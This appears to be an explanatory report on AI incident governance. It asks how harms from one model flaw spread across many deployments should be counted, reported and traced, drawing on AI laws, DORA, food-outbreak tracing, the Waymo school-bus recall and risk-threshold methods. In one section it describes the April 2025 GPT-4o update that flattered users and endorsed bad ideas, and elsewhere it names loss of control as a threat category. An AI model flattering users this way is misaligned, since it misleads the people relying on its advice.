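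The AI Act does treat cases together in one situation. It sets a shorter reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement", which can include the same unlawful practice by one company in at least three EU countries at once. But the rule applies only if the company broke EU laws that protect people's interests, so a flaw in a product that met every legal requirement wouldn't qualify.

The act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, based on "systemic risk". This is a risk of significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety or society that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on a model and the people who use their products. Because the definition covers a danger rather than an event, applying it doesn't require counting incidents. If three hospital vendors built their products on one flawed base model, the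 flaw could in principle be a systemic risk before it had harmed anyone.

A 2025 code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. It lists four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Missed infections are not among them, though developers must also look for other systemic risks. Under the code, their reports of serious incidents should include a root cause analysis and any connected patterns they have noticed. This information would help a regulator recognise a shared flaw, but the code has no threshold for the combined harm.

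The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause, as Gomez and colleagues point out. The rule applies when incidents recur within six months and are together serious enough to count as a major incident, even if none is major on its own. One measure of seriousness is whether more than 100,000 clients are affected. If the same fault locks a different 30,000 clients out of their accounts on each of five occasions within six months, the combined total of 150,000 exceeds that threshold.

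DORA shows that lawmakers can write a workable rule for grouping incidents by cause. But each firm groups only its own incidents. If hospitals had the same duty, each would have one death from the slow-pulse flaw and no others to group with it. The duty would have to fall on the developer or on a regulator that receives reports from all the hospitals.

| Law or bill | Threshold for harm to people | Are related incidents added together? |
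|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Mass casualties | Yes, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| SB 1047, as vetoed | Mass casualties | Yes, for a series of such cyberattacks; unclear for other harms |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | No |
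| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | Probably, if they come from one developer's model |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | No |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death or serious harm to one person's health | No |
| DORA | Several measures, including 100,000 clients | Yes, for one firm's incidents with the same root cause |

### When is an AI incident a disaster?

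The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in 2024 that governments can use in their own rules. It defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm. The hospital deaths could therefore count as one incident, either as a series of events or as the result of a circumstance, such as a flaw that was present all year.

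The OECD defines an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. The definition has no minimum number of deaths. It also allows for widespread and long-lasting effects, so any deaths don't have to happen together.

The 1,000 deaths in the hospital case would be a serious incident, but probably still not a disaster while the flaw stayed hidden, because they would be too scattered to overload any hospital. If the developer withdrew the model everywhere on one day, though, the sudden demand for nurses might disrupt the health system enough to qualify as a disaster.

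The OECD's definition closely resembles that of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which also distinguishes between intensive and extensive disaster risk. Intensive risk comes from severe, fairly rare events such as major earthquakes, while extensive risk comes from less severe, frequent ones such as local floods and landslides. The UN office has long warned that governments neglect extensive risk because each event is small, even though the losses add up.

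The hospital deaths resemble extensive risk in that each accident is small and they happen almost every day. But extensive risk mostly involves local hazards, which a town can reduce by improving its own drains or moving houses off a slope. The hospitals can't remove a flaw from a vendor's model themselves and depend on the vendor to fix it.

### Thresholds for an international response

Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for deciding when governments should coordinate internationally over an AI incident. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause. If it was, some kinds of incident go straight to an international response. These include AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control of an AI system. The researchers borrowed this idea from World Health Organization rules that require countries to report even one case of smallpox.

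For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier ones within a set period that had the same root cause. If there are any, the assessor judges the whole group as one incident. The group needs an international response if the harm is severe and containing it requires several countries to work together. Less urgent cases can lead to an alert, and the rest need no international action.

The 1,000 hospital deaths would almost certainly count as severe if grouped together. But if all the hospitals were in one country and the developer could fix the model alone, other governments would have little to coordinate. The case for a joint response would be much stronger if hospitals in 20 countries used the model and the developer refused to withdraw it. These criteria separate the amount of harm from the reason for involving other countries, which a casualty threshold alone can't do.

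The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted an international response, two an alert and three neither. Two of the five, the Grok images and psychological harm to chatbot users, qualified only because the researchers grouped separate cases together. Even then, neither reached the required severity in any one category of harm when the researchers used the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 out of 5 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine scores for different kinds of harm.

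The psychological harm was also hard to treat as an incident. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of serious mental distress. That figure doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed, since some would have been ill anyway. The harm also has no specific start or end. If governments treated this distress as a trigger for an alert, the alert would never end, but ignoring it could mean missing a large harm.

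The researchers suggest tracking the rate of harm, much as banks track fraud losses and act when they exceed an agreed level. Suppose 5,000 patients a year normally die after staff miss an infection, and the health regulator investigates any rise above 10%. The slow-pulse flaw would add 1,000 deaths, a rise of 20%, and the regulator could act without deciding how many events there were. The method works less well if the flaw was already present when the regulator measured the normal rate, because that rate would already include deaths the flaw caused.

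### Should the thresholds stay per incident?

One argument for per-incident thresholds is that developers need to know when a law applies. Gomez and colleagues accept that SB 53's numbers set clear trigger points. A company can usually tell whether one attack has injured more than 50 people, but it may not know about deaths spread across hundreds of hospitals, or whether its model contributed to each death.

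A total without a time limit would also eventually cover almost any popular product. If a billion people use a chatbot and it makes a fatal mistake for one in every 20 million, about 50 people will die. Regulators with few staff might then spend their time on rare mistakes in ordinary products instead of on weapons and loss of control. Other laws, including those on medical devices, negligence and defective products, already deal with many scattered harms.

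But those laws may work badly when nobody knows that the cases are connected. The developer is often the only organisation that could see the whole pattern, and it has less reason to look for one if the law requires it to assess only single large incidents.

The strongest reason to add up related harm is that it could save lives. If the deaths in the hospital case are evenly spaced, the 51st comes less than three weeks after the first. If the developer had connected the deaths by then, a cumulative threshold of 50 would require it to report them with about 950 deaths still to come. The developer would never have to report them if the threshold of 50 applied to each incident separately.

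Legislators could keep most of the clarity of a per-incident rule by borrowing from DORA. For example, they could require a developer to count together deaths that occur within a 12-month period if it knows, or has good reason to suspect, that they have the same root cause. This would exclude unrelated mistakes by the same chatbot and wouldn't penalise developers for failing to connect deaths they couldn't have known about. But it would give developers a reason not to investigate too closely, unless the law also required them to look for common causes.

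Such a rule would also have to cover accidental harm. If California added it to SB 53 without changing the list of covered conduct, developers would have to count related thefts and cyberattacks together, but not deaths from bad medical advice.

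## How can scattered incidents be traced to one flaw and stopped?

Public health investigators trace scattered illnesses to one source by looking for something the related cases share and other cases lack, such as the same bacterial strain. No single test works as well for AI failures, so investigators have to combine evidence from the model's version, its logs and attempts to reproduce the mistake. If they find the flaw early enough, the developer can fix it before it harms most of the people it would otherwise have reached.

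### Matching cases of food poisoning

An outbreak usually means more cases of a disease than is normal for the place and time of year. For food poisoning, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines an outbreak by its cause instead. Two or more people who get the same illness from the same contaminated food or drink count as one outbreak, even if they live in different states and fall ill weeks apart.

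Investigators can rarely tell from symptoms which cases of food poisoning share a source, so laboratories read the DNA of bacteria from patients and compare the results through PulseNet, a national network. Bacteria with nearly identical DNA probably came from the same source. Investigators then ask the patients whose bacteria match what they ate, trace the suspect foods back through shops and suppliers, and test the food for the same strain.

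In 2011, melons from one Colorado farm infected 147 people in 28 states with the bacterium *Listeria*, and 33 of them died. The CDC counted one outbreak, although the patients had five different strains. Matching strains sorted the patients into five groups, and only the farm connected them all. Similarly, if 12 versions of a hospital model had the same flaw, matching version numbers would sort the deaths into 12 groups, and an investigator would still have to find the shared flaw.

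### Side effects have no fingerprint

A drug leaves no strain to match, so regulators look for statistical patterns in reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = share of the drug's reports that mention a reaction ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

If 20 of 400 reports about a drug (5%) mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5. A widely used rule flags a ratio of at least 2 if there are three or more cases and the result passes a statistical test. A flag is only a reason to investigate, because a newspaper story about liver failure could have prompted the reports.

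The method works best for rare and distinctive harms. Thalidomide, a sedative from the late 1950s, caused limb defects so unusual that doctors noticed the increase. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a clinical trial confirmed the extra risk. The deaths from the slow-pulse flaw are more like the Vioxx cases, because heart patients often die of infections even without the flaw.

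The information may also be spread among people who never speak to each other. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, suggest using the reporting system for agricultural pesticides as a template. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most US state governments all take part in it. An equivalent system for the hospital model would need reports from nurses and bereaved families as well as the vendor.

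### One defect, one recall

Vehicle regulators start from the defect. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how many vehicles may have it and how it will fix them. One recall can cover thousands of vehicles, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car could drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

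The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October, 38 days after that case, the company decided to send out a special update. Every car had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. Waymo owned all the cars and knew which software each was running, so it didn't have to track down customers.

How many events this was depends on what one counts:

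| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Defects in the recall | 1 |
| Vehicles with the defect | 3,067 |
| Traffic citations that Waymo linked to the defect | 12 |
| Incidents documented by Austin's schools by 24 November | 19 |
| Collisions | 0 |

The figure of 19 comes from *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email in which the regulator asked Waymo about the school district's complaint. An FN curve would show nothing, because nobody died.

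It is also unclear when the problem ended. Austin's schools reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. However, Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

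Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same ambiguity in the European Commission's form for AI incidents. The form asks for an end date but doesn't define it, so it could mean the day of the fix or the day the harm stopped. For the school buses, those dates could be months apart.

Two later recalls may involve the same flaw. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars whose software failed to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars after some had entered closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Counting flaws rather than recalls requires finding out whether the November problem was left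 over from June.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI corrected a flaw much faster in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours and ended roughly four days after the release.

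Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the standard tests and a small user trial looked good, so the company released the update. It later acknowledged that none of its release tests had measured flattery.

The company treated this as one faulty update and did not publish how many people were harmed. That number would have been very hard to work out, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and someone who quit a job or stopped taking medicine after the model encouraged it might have done so anyway.

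OpenAI could correct the flaw quickly for two reasons. Almost any conversation could trigger it, so millions of people could notice it within hours. OpenAI also ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. The slow-pulse flaw is harder to notice, because a nurse could use the model for weeks without seeing an infected patient who takes the heart drug.

### What would match two AI failures?

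A model's version is the closest equivalent to a bacterial strain. If two hospitals had deaths while running the same version, the same flaw could have caused the deaths at both. But a shared version is weak evidence when nearly every hospital runs it, just as it would mean little that two food-poisoning patients had both drunk tap water. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's form has fields for software versions and batch numbers, which would at least let a regulator sort reports by version.

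Logs of what the model received and produced serve the same purpose as the interviews about food. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends examining the system's design, its errors in reasoning, and its circumstances, such as the tools it could use. Keeping detailed logs creates a privacy risk, since they may contain medical or other personal information.

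The strongest evidence comes from reproducing the failure. An investigator could give the hospital model a dead patient's record again, check whether the score is still too low, and then change only the pulse. If a faster pulse turns the low score into a high one, and the same happens with records from other hospitals, the deaths probably result from the same flaw. Running an older version of the model on the same records would show whether an update introduced it.

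Reproducing a failure is harder if the model's answers vary. If a flaw appears in one out of ten attempts, an investigator needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reproducing the failure may be impossible if the developer has deleted the old version of the model.

Failures that look identical can also have different causes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The vehicle, city and violation match the earlier cases, but this time the car passed the bus after a person gave it the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents,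 has not yet determined the probable cause. If it blames the worker's mistake, counting this case with the others would make the original software fix look less effective than it was.

### How AI incident databases group reports

The largest public collection of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers build mainly from news stories. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports grouped into 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Each incident has about four reports on average because several articles often cover the same event.

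Its editors soon had to decide how to record repeated failures of one system. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, use the example of a facial recognition system at checkpoints. If every misidentification became a separate incident, the editors would have no time for anything else. McGregor and colleagues proposed calling later cases "variants" of the first if they share its causes, involve the same system and produce similar harm. The third variant of incident 700, for example, would be numbered 700.3.

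This rule counts incidents by cause, but its test is stricter than the one in most insurance contracts. The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) advises against calling something a variant if the system is unknown. It also lets editors record separate incidents when grouping them would hide differences in who was involved or where they happened. A coordinated campaign can have its own record alongside records of individual events within it.

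Under these rules, the 1,000 hospital deaths could enter the database in several ways, depending on what journalists and researchers had published:

| What the sources establish | Likely entry |
|---|---|
| Separate stories about each death, all naming the model and the flaw | One incident and 999 variants |
| Separate stories that mention an AI model but not which one | Up to 1,000 incidents, perhaps linked as related |
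| One investigation that treats the deaths as a single episode | One incident |
| A study that estimates 1,000 extra deaths without identifying any | No incident, but one "issue" |
| Nothing about AI | No entry |

The database's incident count is therefore a poor measure of how many harms occurred. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that one incident number can cover a single injury or a series of injuries that a journalist combined into one story. Self-driving cars cause the opposite problem. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe crash reports with so little technical detail that editors can't tell one failure from another.

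Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from two databases in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They warn that both databases probably miss harm that builds up gradually, because they define an incident as a single event.

### Why more reports may not mean more danger

The number of reports is the rate of harm per use, multiplied by the number of uses and the share of harm that gets reported. Suppose a chatbot makes one fatal mistake per million uses. With 100 million uses a year and 10% of deaths reported, there are ten reports. The next year the developer halves the error rate, use grows fourfold and press attention doubles the reporting rate. Deaths have doubled and each use is half as dangerous, but there are now 40 reports, which someone looking only at reports would mistake for a fourfold rise in danger.

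In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far this distorts real data by comparing 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database with California's official records. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report any collision within ten days and state how many miles their cars drive each year.

The researchers defined six phases for a type of AI harm, from no evidence that it happens to rare and under control. They then used the same statistical rules to assign a phase to each month, once from the database and once from the official records. The two agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, or 13 months. Chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

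κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while California had at least one collision every month. But only a third of the other 39 months matched. The sources also count different things, since journalists ignore most minor bumps. The result is good evidence that press-based counts can't replace mandatory records, but it doesn't mean the individual entries are wrong.

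The mileage data also made it possible to check whether the cars were becoming safer. Incidents in the database stayed roughly level between late 2020 and late 2024, but the number per million miles appeared to fall. That decline was not statistically significant, so the cars may not have become safer.

Abraham and colleagues think experts can do better than the statistical rules. They read the database's reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California, the arrival of its rival Cruise, and Cruise's departure. This is a weak test, because they already knew the industry's history. A panel examining a new kind of hospital software would not have that advantage.

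For the slow-pulse flaw, the equivalent of miles driven is the number of infected patients on the heart drug whom the model scored.

### Stopping the harm partway

Suppose a shared flaw kills two people a day and 10% of the deaths get reported in a form investigators can link. Five linked reports trigger an alarm, and the developer then needs ten days to fix the flaw. The fifth report would come after about 50 deaths, or 25 days. Another 20 people would die during the repair, for a total of about 70. If nobody had connected the deaths, the flaw would have killed 730 people in a year.

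In general, if *k* is the number of linked reports needed, *q* the share of deaths reported, *d* the deaths per day and *T* the days needed for a fix,

expected deaths ≈ k/q + dT

| Situation | Deaths before the alarm | Deaths during the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Half of deaths reported | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 6% of deaths reported | 83 | 20 | 103 |
| Alarm after two linked reports | 20 | 20 | 40 |
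| Fix takes one day | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| 20 deaths a day | 50 | 200 | 250 |

These figures are averages. The number of deaths before the alarm has a standard deviation of about 21 from chance alone, so it could easily be 70 or more.

A reporting rate of 10% may be optimistic. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects in 2006 and found that 94% went unreported in the median study, which is the reason for the 6% row. Automatic monitoring would help, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies also have a legal reason to write less down. The database's founder, McGregor (2026), argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a detailed record of harm could become evidence against a company in court.

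Late reporting also delays the alarm. The self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied had an average reporting delay of 170 days. If every report in the example arrived that late, another 340 people would die before the alarm.

The low threshold of five works only because the reports are linked. Suppose, as before, that 5,000 patients a year die after staff miss an infection for ordinary reasons. If 10% of those deaths also produced reports, an alarm that counted unsorted reports would go off about every four days, and investigators would have to raise the threshold or ignore the alarm. A good matching test separates the flaw's victims from other patients, as DNA matching does for food poisoning.

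Finally, how long a repair takes depends on who controls the copies of the model. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because it ran the model itself. Abraham and colleagues contrast robotaxis with deepfake tools, which make realistic fake images and videos of people. Users had copied the deepfake software thousands of times, and no company or regulator could recall it. If hospitals had downloaded and changed the slow-pulse model, a corrected version from the developer might reach only some of them.

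### When the trigger strikes everywhere at once

If reports arrive immediately, the number of deaths before the alarm doesn't depend on the death rate. At 2,000 deaths a day, the fifth report would come after about 36 minutes, when about 50 people had died. But another 20,000 people would die during a ten-day repair.

In the extreme case, a flaw causes all its deaths before anyone can respond. Suppose every copy of a model mishandles the change of year, and 730 patients die shortly after midnight on 1 January, as many as the slower flaw would kill in a year without a response. By morning there might be 73 reports of the same failure, which would make the cause much easier to find, but too late to save those patients. The response to the slower flaw would prevent about 660 of the 730 deaths.

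Hospitals and developers have to prepare for such a trigger in advance. Hospitals could keep nurses trained to check patients without the model, or use different models. A developer can release an update to a few hospitals first, which might limit a failure like the CrowdStrike outage. But a staged release reveals only flaws that are triggered during the early stage. The first known school-bus case came after Waymo's August software went into wide use in mid-September. A flaw triggered by a certain date would go unnoticed in any earlier trial.

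This problem can arise even when the deaths don't happen together. Suppose a model misreads thousands of cancer scans in one week, and the affected patients die at different times over the next five years. Withdrawing the model after that week would not help them, but calling them back for new scans still could. The time to respond runs from the wrong result until treatment no longer works, and hospitals can use it only if they kept a record of whose scans the model read.

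## How should a risk assessment record a flaw shared by many deployments?

A risk assessment should record a shared flaw in a single entry that covers every deployment with the flaw. The entry should give both the expected harm and the spread of possible death tolls. If assessors only check each deployment against its own limit, every deployment can pass even when one flaw could kill a million people across all of them.

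### A million deployments within the limit

Suppose a million people with diabetes each use a copy of the same AI model to work out their insulin doses, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing its user. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the same figure in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) as a guideline for the upper limit of its lowest category of risk. HSE generally regards a person's risk of death below that limit as insignificant.

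If a million people each use a copy of an AI system, and each faces a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by it, the expected toll is one death a year. This is true whether the copies fail independently or the whole risk comes from one shared flaw that would kill every user in the same year. But the standard deviation is about one death with independent failures and 1,000 with the shared flaw, which has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a million deaths. A limit on the risk from each copy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because each user faces the same risk in both.

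HSE accepts that limits on individual risk are not enough, because each person's average risk may be low while the total risk across the population is more than society will accept.

Other industries also set limits per unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year at that limit would have such a failure about once a decade. The limit applies only to the average rate, so it does not restrict how many aircraft a single flaw could bring down in the same week.

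### The same deaths against a criterion line

HSE also regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people in a single event are likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. To apply this benchmark to other death tolls, an assessor has to draw an FN criterion line through that point and choose its slope.

A line with slope −α allows events with *n* or more deaths at a yearly frequency of L/n^α. Evans and Høj give a formula for how far a risk exceeds such a line:

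v = the largest value, over all n, of F(n) × n^α / L

Here F(n) is the expected yearly frequency of events with at least *n* deaths. HSE's benchmark makes L equal to 0.01 for a slope of −1 and 0.5 for a slope of −2. If the shared flaw's million deaths count as one event, the results for the insulin model are as follows:

| | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 times the limit | 2 times the limit |
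| One shared flaw | 100 times the limit | 2 million times the limit |
| Most copies that could pass, if failures are independent | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Most copies that could pass, if they share the flaw | 10,000 | about 700 |

Both situations count the same under the gentler line. Under the steeper line they differ by a factor of a million, because each death in a million-death event has a million times the weight of a death that happens alone. But if an assessor counted the flaw's deaths as separate events, the results would fall to 100 and 2, the same as for independent failures.

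HSE moved away from giving large accidents extra weight. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for HSE's inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, put the benchmark on a line with a slope of −1. It also told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths, because research had questioned mathematical formulas for disaster aversion. The guidance gives its upper boundary as 75,000, without a unit. The figure makes sense as deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year, which is the expected toll of a site that touches the line at every death toll up to 1,000. The insulin model's one expected death a year would be about 13 times that boundary, with or without a shared flaw.

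These multiples don't establish whether an AI risk is tolerable. The benchmark comes from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the benchmark may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* describes societal risk as large numbers of people "being killed in one go", which doesn't fit scattered deaths. FN lines can also give inconsistent results when an assessor combines two systems, as described earlier.

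HSE's definition of a single industrial activity is more useful. It includes all the chemical units that one company controls at one site, an entire cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A pipeline may pass through dozens of towns, yet its operator has to assess the risk as a whole. By analogy, a model that one company runs or updates for a million users could be one activity. The analogy is weaker if users have downloaded the model and changed it, because nobody controls all the copies.

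### Splitting a bank into copies

Bank regulators have a similar problem. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, argue that a bank's own value-at-risk can fail to reflect the danger the bank poses to the financial system. They measure that danger as the system's value-at-risk when the bank is in distress minus the system's value-at-risk when the bank is in its median state.

Suppose a large bank splits into ten equal banks that hold the same investments in the same proportions. The system is no safer, since whatever ruins one will ruin all ten. But a regulator who assessed them one at a time might decide that none was big enough to matter. Under Adrian and Brunnermeier's measure, each of the ten scores the same as the original bank. When losses follow a bell curve, the measure depends on how volatile the system is and how strongly the bank's losses correlate with the system's, and splitting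 the bank changes neither.

This holds only for losses measured as percentages. The dollar version of the measure multiplies the result by the bank's size, so each copy gets a tenth of the original figure. A regulator who compared each copy's dollar figure with a fixed limit would repeat the mistake of checking a million insulin models one by one.

An assessor could adapt the idea to AI by asking how many people in total are likely to die if the model has killed someone in this deployment. For the insulin model, the answer is about two if failures are independent (the known victim and one expected elsewhere) and a million if the shared flaw caused the death. Dividing the copies among more companies wouldn't lower the second number.

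The question has to be about deaths the model caused. Suppose users' own mistakes, such as entering the wrong weight, are 99 times as likely to kill them as the flaw is. Then a death of unknown cause has only a 1% chance of coming from the flaw, and the expected total falls to about 10,000. Similarly, Adrian and Brunnermeier point out that a venture capital firm's distress is weak evidence of a wider crisis if most of its troubles are specific to the firm, even though a wider crisis would probably hurt it.

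They estimated their measure from the weekly share prices of 1,823 financial institutions, and no comparable record exists for AI deployments. They also advise regulators against using the measure as an explicit target or as a basis for taxes. So the case for borrowing from banking rests on the argument about copies rather than on a number that AI regulators could calculate today.

### Limits for a whole fleet

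Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, apply this reasoning to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They call all the agents that share a base model a fleet. They propose one limit for each task an agent performs and another for the whole fleet, because a joint failure could exceed the fleet's limit while every task stayed within its own.

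Expected shortfall measures the fleet's risk as the average harm in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of years. For the insulin model, this is about 4.4 deaths if failures are independent. With the shared flaw it is 100, because a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths averages out at 100 over the worst 1% of years. The shared flaw's risk is therefore about 23 times as high by this measure. With a slope of −1 the two risks are equal, and with a slope of −2 they differ by a factor of a million.

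Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding agents doesn't dilute a common shock. If a shock with probability *p* does harm *M* to each agent, and the agents' other losses are independent and average μ, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

where τ is the cutoff, 0.99 for the worst 1%. The formula assumes that *p* is no greater than 1 − τ. The number of agents doesn't appear in it. With no common shock, the result is just μ, the average loss. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a fleet on one base model should get no credit for diversification, so an assessor should add up the agents' worst cases as if they would all happen together.

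Their result fits a bad update or an attack that works on every copy at once, but it fits the slow-pulse flaw in the hospital case less well. Each patient triggers that flaw separately, so treating the correlation between hospitals as close to 1 would greatly overstate the chance of a bad day and moderately overstate the chance of a bad year. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and describe estimating real ones as the central open problem.

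### What should one entry cover?

An assessor could make an entry for each deployment, each flaw or each developer, or for the total toll over a stated period.

One option is to record the flaw separately for each deployment. Hospitals can do this easily because they know their own alert settings, staffing and patients, but each hospital sees only its own share of the danger. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes how this gives each organisation an incentive to choose the most capable model available, even if everyone would be safer with a mixture. A hospital's own entry would include the benefit of the better model but not the risk created when 1,000 hospitals choose it.

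Separate records are also hard to add up unless they include how much people used the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that incident reports rarely include this, so nobody can turn a count of failures into a rate. They suggest public registries of how many copies are in use, or of how many hours of tasks or how many calls to other software those copies have completed.

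A risk assessment could keep one entry for each flaw. This groups the harms that a single repair could prevent and gives investigators somewhere to attach new reports. But a flaw that nobody suspects gets no entry. A developer could also make a flaw look smaller by describing it more narrowly. If a flaw involves ten heart drugs that slow the pulse, for example, the developer might record a separate flaw for each drug, with 100 deaths per flaw. If the score is the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.2, the ten flaws would total about 2,510, compared with about 3,980 for one flaw that causes 1,000 deaths.

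A risk assessment could have one entry for each developer, covering everything it sells. The entry would include flaws that nobody has found, and it would be clear who had to act. But the developer may not know where its models end up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a small number of models now underpin applications in many sectors, which makes it hard for developers and regulators to monitor everything a model supports. A company could also divide its products among subsidiaries, just as the bank could split into copies.

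Recording one entry per developer would also miss mistakes that several companies' models share. Two developers might each report a tolerable risk when both are describing the same risk.

**Total toll over a period.** A yearly total includes unexplained deaths and can reveal a slow rise that other methods miss. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, many AI developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be their previous model or a competitor's. If each version is 5% more dangerous than the last and still passes, the twentieth new version will be about 2.7 times as dangerous as the original. However, a total mixes unrelated harms, and no single organisation is responsible for it.

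The main entry in the risk register should be the flaw itself, because that is what someone has to fix. The register also needs an entry for each component that many deployments share, to cover flaws that nobody has found yet. Nagaraj and Lee would list base models, standard instructions, tools and document collections, each with its version, and would require a new review whenever the base model changed. Assessors could then use yearly totals to check whether the other entries had missed something.

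### The unit in AI risk thresholds

Most current AI risk thresholds apply to a model or system, which is a better unit than a deployment because it covers every copy. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers agreed to set thresholds for severe risks from "a model or system". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the safety frameworks that companies have published since then. These frameworks mostly define capability levels that would require a response, such as tighter security or a pause in deployment.

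*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that capability thresholds are the most common approach in these frameworks. They are easier to apply than limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, since developers can test a model before release. But they are a poor way to find the flaw in the hospital model, because that flaw comes from something the model can't do, and misreading more patients would not bring the model closer to a threshold.

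In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that companies also set limits on estimated risk, although they thought the estimates were too unreliable to settle decisions alone. They would assess risk for each major decision, such as whether to release a model, which helps because one decision can expose every user. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the system's overall remaining risk. A hospital model would then need something like an entry for the flaw and a total, though the act doesn't give a number for either.

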